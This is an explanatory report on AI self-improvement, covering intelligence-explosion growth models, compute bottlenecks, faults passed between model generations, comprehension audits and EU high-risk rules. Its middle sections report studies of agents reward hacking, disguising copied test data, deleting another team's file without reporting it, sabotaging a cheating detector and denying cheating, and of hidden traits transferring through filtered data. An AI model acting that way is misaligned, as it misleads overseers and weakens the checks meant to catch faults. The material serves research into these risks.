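Diminishing returns counteract this speed-up, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson give the example of an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time.

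Now suppose that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last: two, then three, then four and a half. The doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. The tipping point is where each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the one before.

### The growth model

Economists summarise this balance in one number, the *returns to research* $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If $A$ is software efficiency and $W$ is total research effort, then $A$ is proportional to $W^r$.

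Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort added each month is proportional to $A$, since software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many researchers. Putting the two relations together gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{\,1-1/r},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of $A$. If $r$ is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth gets faster as software improves. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows. At exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a steady rate. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before.

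The table starts each case with a first doubling of three months.

| $r$ | First three doublings (months) | Gain in year one | Gain in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3, 4.0, 5.4 | 8 times | 3 times |
| 1.0 | 3, 3, 3 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 1.2 | 3, 2.7, 2.4 | 31 times | 7,600 times |

The case with $r=1.2$ cannot continue forever. Its doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 27 months, making efficiency infinite. In real research, some steps must be done in sequence, and chips have a maximum speed. $r$ must also fall as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do, reaching zero at that limit.

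Nobody knows how far off the limit on software efficiency is. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that it lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first systems that can fully automate AI research. With $r=1.2$, progress becomes ten times faster than at the start only after about 20 doublings of efficiency, a millionfold gain (6 orders of magnitude). Software would reach the limit at about that point if the low end of their range is right, but could improve by another 10 orders of magnitude if the high end is.

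### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the work AI software does per unit of computing power grows about 2.5 times a year, while staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4 times. On these estimates, software efficiency doubles about 1.07 times for each doubling of staff, which puts $r$ at about 1.07.

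Eth and Davidson relied mainly on an analysis of image recognition by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) counted published papers instead and covered language models as well as image recognition.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range | Estimate given by |
|---|---|---|---|
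| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, by papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, by laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

Estimates for other kinds of software vary more widely. Forethought's report lists central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson raised their figure to a best guess of 1 to 4 to account for gains from fine-tuning and new capabilities, which efficiency measures partly miss. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical data come from years when computing power was growing fast.

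Most of these ranges include 1, and the data behind them are poor. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which modern language models use and which owe much to work on computer vision. The rate of software progress is just as uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates that run from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for everything that goes into a model. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the low estimate gives an $r$ of about 0.5 and the high one about 2.7. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

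Using a single $r$ also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace one excellent one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The 2026 model therefore has two conditions. AI must get cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do, and it must take over new tasks quickly enough that the work left to people does not limit overall progress. Each condition has its own version of $r$, and both must exceed 1.

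The estimate for the second condition is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

The estimate of 3.45 may be too high. It is based on METR's time horizons and assumes that an AI model can do every research task below a certain length. AI models' poor results on METR's judgement tasks count against that assumption. If judgement is hard to automate regardless of task length, people will remain a bottleneck for longer than the estimate implies.

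Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop of AI improving AI sustains itself today, while people still do part of the work. They calculate that it would if each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and they see signs that it is rising. This estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are weak evidence, so the gap between the actual gain and 15% is uncertain. The estimate still suggests that the loop amplifies the effect of adding chips and staff, and would fade if they stopped growing.

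### The computing-power objection

Researchers have to run a new training method to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. If chips limit the number of experiments, millions of automated researchers could end up waiting for the same machines. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They point out that, of the fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each growing about three- to fourfold a year. They also note that decades of better programming tools have automated much of the work in research without an explosion in results. They concede that all this evidence is weak.

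Economists often model such limits with a formula in which two inputs only partly replace each other:

$$Y=\left[\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is computing power, $L$ is research labour, and $\rho$ measures how easily one can replace the other. $K$ and $L$ both equal 1 today. If $\rho$ is negative and $K$ stays at 1, even unlimited labour cannot raise $Y$ above $2^{-1/\rho}$. Erdil and Barnett borrow an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing that corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4. Progress could then never exceed about six times today's pace, and it would slow again as ideas became harder to find. The ceiling is 32 times today's pace if $\rho=-0.2$ and about 1,000 times if $\rho=-0.1$.

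In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replied that factory data come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could raise labour by many factors of ten. He argues that the data also cover only the effect of adding workers, not the effect of making them cleverer or faster at thinking. He finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible because unlimited expert labour could do so much to improve the design of experiments. This last argument rests mostly on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers.

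A better reply is that research needs experiments, and software progress lets each experiment use less computing power. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and those grow as the models do. Davidson responds that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power. The number of near-full-size experiments the world could run therefore fell over ten years, but algorithmic progress did not slow. That is good evidence that smaller experiments can produce much of the progress. But the supply of chips for small experiments was multiplying over the same period, so the record does not show what would happen if that supply stopped growing.

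Data from AI companies have not settled the question. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and the models gave divergent results. Chan and colleagues interpret this work as showing that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether this condition holds. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, but a new architecture might behave differently at full size.

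Even a milder dependence on chips could stop the loop. Ho and Whitfill consider the case $\rho=0$, in which adding labour can raise the pace without limit. They estimate from spending that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input and labour for one third. Extra AI researchers add only to the labour part, so the effective $r$ is a third of the original estimate. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also fall below 1. Davidson treats the same case as easily sufficient for an explosion. They therefore disagree partly about whether the historical estimates of $r$ already include the contribution of growing computing power, and by how much to reduce them if they do.

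Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment to answer this question. A company could give groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how many software improvements each group finds. Until someone does this, Davidson's own estimate is a reasonable indication of how uncertain the answer is. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could multiply the effective computing power for training by 100,000 in under a year.

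### What the September 2026 paper claims

Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude that a software-driven explosion is possible and serious enough to prepare for, but agree with Cunningham and colleagues that productivity gains are still below the threshold for one.

Their argument addresses four possible obstacles. They take Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as a sign that AI could overcome diminishing returns. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. They think a shortage of training data may slow progress less in AI research, where agents can test a change and see the result quickly, than in fields such as biology, where feedback comes from the physical world. Tasks that are hard to automate need not stop the speed-up if automation advances fast enough, though the support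 for this is theoretical.

The last obstacle is that training runs take a long time. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model after its main training. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten runs. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold efficiency gain could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for training a more capable model.

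In the paper's calculation, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The calculation starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, today's estimated rate for training software, and assumes that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

That 76% depends on more than $r$. The general growth model has two parameters, $\lambda$ for how strongly the pace responds to extra labour at a given moment and $\beta$ for how quickly ideas get harder to find:

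$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}L^{\lambda},\qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

With $L$ proportional to $A$, the exponent in the growth rate is $\lambda-\beta$, which equals $1-1/r$ only when $\lambda=1$. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$. With $\lambda$ at 1.40, doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's observation that extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. Tadepalli allows $\lambda$ no higher than 1. With $\lambda=1$ and the same $r$, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

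The larger problem is that the calculation leaves out computing power. The paper acknowledges this and makes its result conditional on no other bottleneck appearing. But Ho and Whitfill would cut the estimates of $r$ it uses to a third of their value to account for computing power, and progress would then not accelerate. The 18-month figure is best read as the model's result if the computing-power objection is wrong.

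### When progress outruns the people checking it

Tests, incident reports and laws take time, and the more AI changes in the meantime, the less useful they are. Suppose an evaluator needs three months to test a model and write up the findings. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, it will have grown by a factor of about 1.6 by the time the report appears. At ten times that pace, it will have grown by a factor of about 100, and the report will describe a system the company has long since replaced. If the replacement can do something dangerous that the tested model could not, it could cause harm before the next review begins.

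Outsiders may not know that a replacement exists, because companies use their most advanced research systems internally first. Incident reports arrive after the event, and new legislation usually follows much later. Forethought's report adds that limits based on computing power would go out of date quickly, because after a 30-fold gain in efficiency, a developer could train an equally capable model with a thirtieth of the chips.

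AI could help some defences keep up. Software can find and repair security flaws as fast as other software can find and exploit them, although organisations may be slower to install the repairs. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues make a similar point about institutions, which already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. They also warn that a rushed response could produce overly broad or unenforceable rules. But visibly faster progress might push governments to act sooner, and AI could help officials forecast and plan.

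The damage would also depend on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work. This acceleration could stall on its own, because an algorithm already running at half its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient. Regulators would then have more time than the efficiency figures suggest, at least outside fields such as programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check.

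Much of the mismatch does not require $r$ to exceed 1. A large automated workforce would produce a one-time jump in speed, whatever happened afterwards. Eth and Davidson guess that it could cut software's doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the doubling time fell to one month and $r$ were only 0.7, the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Systems that could already do all of AI research would still improve software about 30-fold in less than a year. Faster growth from more chips and staff, or the partial automation companies have now, can also leave a yearly review out of date without any self-sustaining loop.

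The value of $r$ determines whether the checks can catch up. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and a schedule that was too slow in the first year may be adequate in the third. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and any interval written into law eventually becomes too long if the acceleration lasts long enough. A rule could avoid this by requiring a check at each step in capability, before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, instead of at fixed dates. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare such measures in advance, including possible limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, because they expect an explosion to move faster than normal policymaking.

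## Can faults pass from one AI system to the next without people noticing?

Risk can also build up while progress stays steady. When one AI system helps to make another, a fault in the first can end up in the second, and then in whatever the second helps to make. The fault might be a bias, a gap in knowledge or a habit of cheating. It can spread or survive in four ways:

- The builder passes it on through training data that it writes, selects or scores.
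- The builder makes the same mistake in every model it works on.
- The builder raises a model's test score without making the model better.
- People stop understanding the work well enough to catch the fault.

### Traits that pass through training data

Developers filter AI-written training data to keep unwanted content out. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can get through even when the filter removes every visible trace of it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

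1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, standing instructions to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student on what remains. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instructions.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

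The student often names the cat. Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student having the same initial weights. The teacher's trait slightly changes which numbers it picks, and a student that trains to imitate those numbers shifts towards the teacher in other respects too. A love of cats is harmless, but they found the same effect with a teacher they had trained to misbehave.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. A student trained by adjusting all its weights named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest possible low-rank adapter (LoRA). LoRA is a common, inexpensive method that freezes the original weights and trains a small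 add-on. Using more unique examples also strengthened the effect.

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a by-product of LoRA, because it peaked with a medium-sized LoRA add-on and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Feng and colleagues found that the peak vanished once they tuned the training step size separately for each add-on. They also strengthened the transfer without changing the add-on's size, by penalising large weights. These results are good evidence that LoRA itself is not the cause.

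Nief and colleagues' other finding, that the effect is fragile, is better supported. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a standard system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). It mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 13% when the prompt was blank, compared with 9% before training. A trait this fragile may never appear in use, or may appear only under conditions that the safety testers did not try.

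The transfer is much weaker when teacher and student do not share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. They counted how often a biased teacher's student had a stronger preference than every control student.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
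|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

These models are tiny, and most have 160 million weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen models of about 7 billion weights. The risk from meaningless-looking data is therefore greatest when a model writes fine-tuning data for its own base model, and small when it writes data for a successor that a company trains from scratch.

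Ordinary text can carry a trait even to models from other families. In experiments on "phantom transfer", a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday questions. Rules and an AI judge that has been told what to look for then remove every answer that seems to hint at the preference. Student models trained on the remaining answers still pick it up. Feng and colleagues note that people and AI judges can often find subtle hints in the remaining text, so better filters might help. But *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that deleting the harmful actions from AI-written records of agents at work did not stop models trained on those records from misbehaving.

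A builder can also pass on a trait without writing anything. *Logit-linear selection* picks pairs of answers from an existing collection of feedback data by how much an instruction $s$, such as "you love owls", would shift a model $\pi$ towards the preferred answer $r^+$ over the rejected answer $r^-$ to a question $p$:

$$w=\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)}-\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}.$$

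A student that trains on the pairs with the highest $w$ can acquire the trait, even though the teacher wrote none of the text. AI systems that filter data or grade answers constantly make this kind of selection, even if not deliberately. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in a form of distillation where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only the probabilities for each next token. Training repeatedly on a few hundred texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts produced.

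In most of these experiments, researchers planted a known trait and then looked for it. A company checking a real model would not know what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that earlier defences depend on knowing the trait in advance, and proposes a way to discover traits without that knowledge.

### Losing the rare cases

Copying can also lose information. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on text from its predecessor, used the new model to write training text for the next one, and repeated the process. The models became worse at predicting real text, and rare cases disappeared first. They called this *model collapse*.

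A simple statistical version shows why it happens. Fit a bell curve to $n$ measurements, draw $n$ new values from the fitted curve, and fit a curve to those. A sample tends to miss the extremes, so the standard estimate of the variance $\sigma^2$, a measure of spread, shrinks a little each time. After $k$ rounds its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2.$$

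With 100 values per round, the curve loses about 63% of its variance in 100 rounds.

Collapse is avoidable. Shumailov and colleagues saw much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round. Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared training on only the newest synthetic data with training on all the data collected so far. In their mathematical model, a simple linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error if the data accumulates. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models.

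A general loss of quality is easier to notice than a hidden trait because test scores fall. A loss confined to unusual inputs is harder to notice. For example, a small tax model trained only on a large model's questions and answers could do well on common returns but fail on rare ones. A test set from the same large model would probably lack the rare returns too, so it could miss the failure.

### One builder, many models

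Different teams of people tend to make different mistakes when they train models, but copies of one AI agent may repeat the same mistake. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, a benchmark to improve it on, one advanced chip and ten hours. The agents could use any training method, but not the benchmark's test questions.

One of the benchmarks measures how well a model calls software functions. Its online copy has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this, and the problem affected three of the four base models it trained for that benchmark. A person could easily make the same mistake, but if a thousand customers used the same agent, many of them could get a model with the same inflated score, and comparing their models would not reveal the problem.

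The choice of builder also matters when the builder only writes training data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* reports that how much the trained agents misbehaved depended on which model had written their data, even when nobody had told that model to include harmful actions.

Similarly, agents that learn from records of their own work can repeat their mistakes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that such agents became less safe, and traced this to records of carrying out tasks, which made the agents more inclined to act in situations that called for caution.

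One advantage of a common source is that, once someone finds the fault, fixing the builder protects every model it makes afterwards. The models it has already made still need repair.

### Building to the score

An AI agent that builds models usually works towards a score, and it may find a way to raise the score without doing the job. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The model it builds then looks better than it is.

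*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. AI agents had to build prediction models from tables of data, and each task contained a shortcut that would raise the public test score but fail on fresh data. In one task, records from the same source, such as a user or device, appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's typical result instead of learning to predict it. A lender's credit model built this way would look excellent on existing customers and do much worse on new applicants.

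Across seven agents, AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often did not get as far as running an experiment, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. An explicit warning against reward hacking lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Most of the agents that cheated named the shortcut or questioned the method as they worked, so they rarely cheated out of ignorance.

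The agents that Rank and colleagues tested cheated less often. An AI judge flagged test data in the training material 23 times, including 12 times in 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. In one case that agent had added a suffix to the names of copied test functions, which made the copying harder to spot.

Newer models can do much better. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios, each with five repeats. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in a Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA,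 2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios are ordinary agent tasks, not model-building, so these rates don't measure cheating in AI research. They do show that frequent cheating is not inevitable and that a customer's choice of model greatly affects how often it happens. Even a low rate adds up when a company runs many agents. At 0.8%, about eight in a thousand runs would involve cheating.

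Cheating in training can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of trials. Using such a model to build other models would be dangerous, because it could weaken the checks on them. Anthropic largely prevented this wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study that also found that cheating in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

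The effects of other narrow training spread less reliably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) examined whether training models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes them harmful in unrelated conversations. It did so consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The harm appeared late in training, after the models had nearly mastered the task, so stopping earlier could often prevent it. Larger models were more susceptible, so the result is less reassuring for the biggest companies.

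### People who no longer understand the work

A person who understands how a model was made can catch some of these faults, but that becomes harder as AI produces more of the work. Bodkin and colleagues examined code reviews in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

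If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, comments per line would fall to about 35% of the earlier level. A drop of that size could therefore happen without reviewers becoming lazier, but each line would still get much less attention. Among accounts that submitted changes in bulk, usually with automated tools, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell below 30%, compared with about 80% for ordinary changes without signs of AI.

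These are open-source projects, and a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. But statements from inside the large companies suggest a similar trend. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not much faster on average.

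Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that automation could introduce faults that are hard to notice and costly to undo. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code in minutes, but if the fault has already affected a model's training, the company may have to retrain the model. They therefore recommend that developers understand in detail how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe, even when AI does most of the work.

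### The risk over ten generations

Suppose that each new generation of a model has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious fault that every check misses. The figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such fault in ten generations is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

A small risk per generation has become a 40% risk overall, with no acceleration at all. An additional check between generations can reduce it a great deal:

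| Share of missed faults that the new check catches | Risk per generation | Risk over ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% |
| Half | 2.5% | 22% |
| 80% | 1% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 2% |

The new check has to catch faults that the existing checks miss. Suppose the 5% comes from a 20% chance that a fault arises and a 25% chance that the reviewer misses it. Adding a second reviewer that also misses 25% of faults, but independently of the first, cuts the risk over ten generations from 40% to about 12%. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same faults, the risk stays at 40%.

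Shared blind spots also link one generation to the next. If the builder and checker at one company in ten share a blind spot that lets a serious fault through in half of all generations, and the other nine companies don't have this problem, the average risk is still 5% per generation. But the chance that any given company misses a fault within ten generations is only about 10%, not the 40% that independence would imply. The affected company can expect to miss five. In this example, assuming independence overstates how many companies miss a fault and understates how many faults an affected company misses. A company can't tell from its own record whether it is affected, because the record leaves out the faults it missed. If many companies buy the same builder, they may all be affected at the same time.

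Agents that work together can also copy faults from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too, although these agents rarely cheated when working alone. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that had seen a successful cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no record of teammates' work (70%, against 32% for agents that had seen an empty record). A check that finds a cheat but leaves it in the shared record may therefore stop that cheat but lead other agents to copy it.

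### How automation can catch faults

People also make many of these mistakes. Prasad and colleagues cite a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan, who found that published studies often have records from the same source in both their training and test data. None of the experiments on cheating agents gave the same tasks to people under the same pressure, so they cannot show that replacing people with AI makes such faults more common.

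AI systems can also check far more work than people can. Rank and colleagues' AI judge examined the code and data from every run and found copied questions that agents had presented as new examples. Some agents took their own precautions. One wrote a filter that searched its training data for more than 70 signs of test questions. Another was about to use a forbidden model but reread its instructions and decided against it.

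AI judges do not necessarily favour models from their own family either. Prasad and colleagues' two judges, from the Claude and GPT families, agreed on 93.6% of runs and showed no significant leniency towards agents from their own family. A judge from a third family, with no agents in the test, gave similar results. High agreement could mean that the judges share blind spots, but the researchers also checked the verdicts against human annotations. The judges also had scores on data that the agents never saw, which is a large advantage over a reviewer who only reads an agent's report.

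Asking the builder itself works much less well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would admit to cheating in cybersecurity exercises. The models had taken forbidden shortcuts in roughly 9 to 14% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

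Good behaviour can also survive further training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness. They expected the second stage to undo much of the first, but 84% of the safety gains remained. So later generations need not accumulate faults, especially if someone tests each one with data that the builder could not have seen.

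### Comprehension audits

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for a model understand how it was made. Testing the model itself does not show this. An audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. The auditors, preferably from outside the company, choose a piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method, and question the people who directed it and accepted the results.

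The staff get short notice, and may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. They must thoroughly understand the design, what the software does and why they made their main decisions. They need only be familiar with the findings and their analysis, and don't have to explain the model's internal workings beyond what the field understands. No single person has to know everything, as long as each important aspect has at least one person who can answer questions about it.

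The work can pass, fail, or pass on condition that the team fixes a gap. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release systems, and the company would have to withdraw the affected ones. The auditors would not blame individuals, because staff who fear punishment have more reason to cram or cheat.

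Auditors can check only a sample. If a share $f$ of all work would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability $d$ is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-d)}{\ln(1-f)},$$

rounded up. When a quarter of the work would fail, 9 audits give a 90% chance of finding a failure. When only 5% would fail, it takes 45. The formula assumes independent failures, as the ten-generation example did. Audits are therefore suited to detecting a widespread loss of understanding, and could easily miss one badly understood change unless other signs led the auditors to it.

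No company has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They acknowledge that the grading rules are immature, that there are few qualified auditors, and that auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it. If a pilot found no gaps, it could be because the staff understood their work or because the audit was too weak to detect gaps.

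Passing an audit would not make a model safe. A team could explain every step of its training process and still miss a trait that had passed through a list of numbers. The audit tests whether people understand their work, and does not require anyone to search the data for hidden traits or explain the model's internals. Audits would help more with the other faults. A researcher who had to explain where the training data came from and why the score rose would have a good reason to look for copied test questions before the auditors did.

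## What does "high risk" mean in EU law, and are AI-building systems on the list?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires checks before sale for AI systems that it classes as *high-risk*, but EU law does not require comprehension audits.

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as "a product safety legislation at heart". The EU regulates lifts, toys and medical devices in much the same way. A manufacturer shows that its product meets common safety rules before selling it, and national authorities then check what is on the market. The AI Act gives the manufacturer's role to the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

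The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Lawmakers judged whole types of product and use in advance and listed the high-risk ones in two annexes, instead of having an authority estimate the risk of each new system. A provider therefore mainly has to work out whether its system matches an entry. A dangerous system that matches none is not legally high-risk. Classifying a system as high-risk doesn't ban it, since a separate article deals with prohibited uses.

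### Two routes into the class

Article 6 contains both routes. The first covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, and Annex I lists those laws. Under the amended wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, a system must meet two conditions:

1. It is itself such a product, or its provider intends it as a *safety component* of one.
2. The product-safety law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

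The second route is Annex III, which lists uses of AI in eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education | Deciding admissions, grading, detecting cheating in tests |
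| Employment | Selecting job applicants, evaluating workers |
| Essential services | Credit scores, public benefits, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating evidence, profiling people during investigations |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

AI development is not one of these areas, or one of the uses listed within them. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so a use can be added only by formal amendment, not by analogy.

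The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026 and took comments until July. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the law firm Jones Day expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

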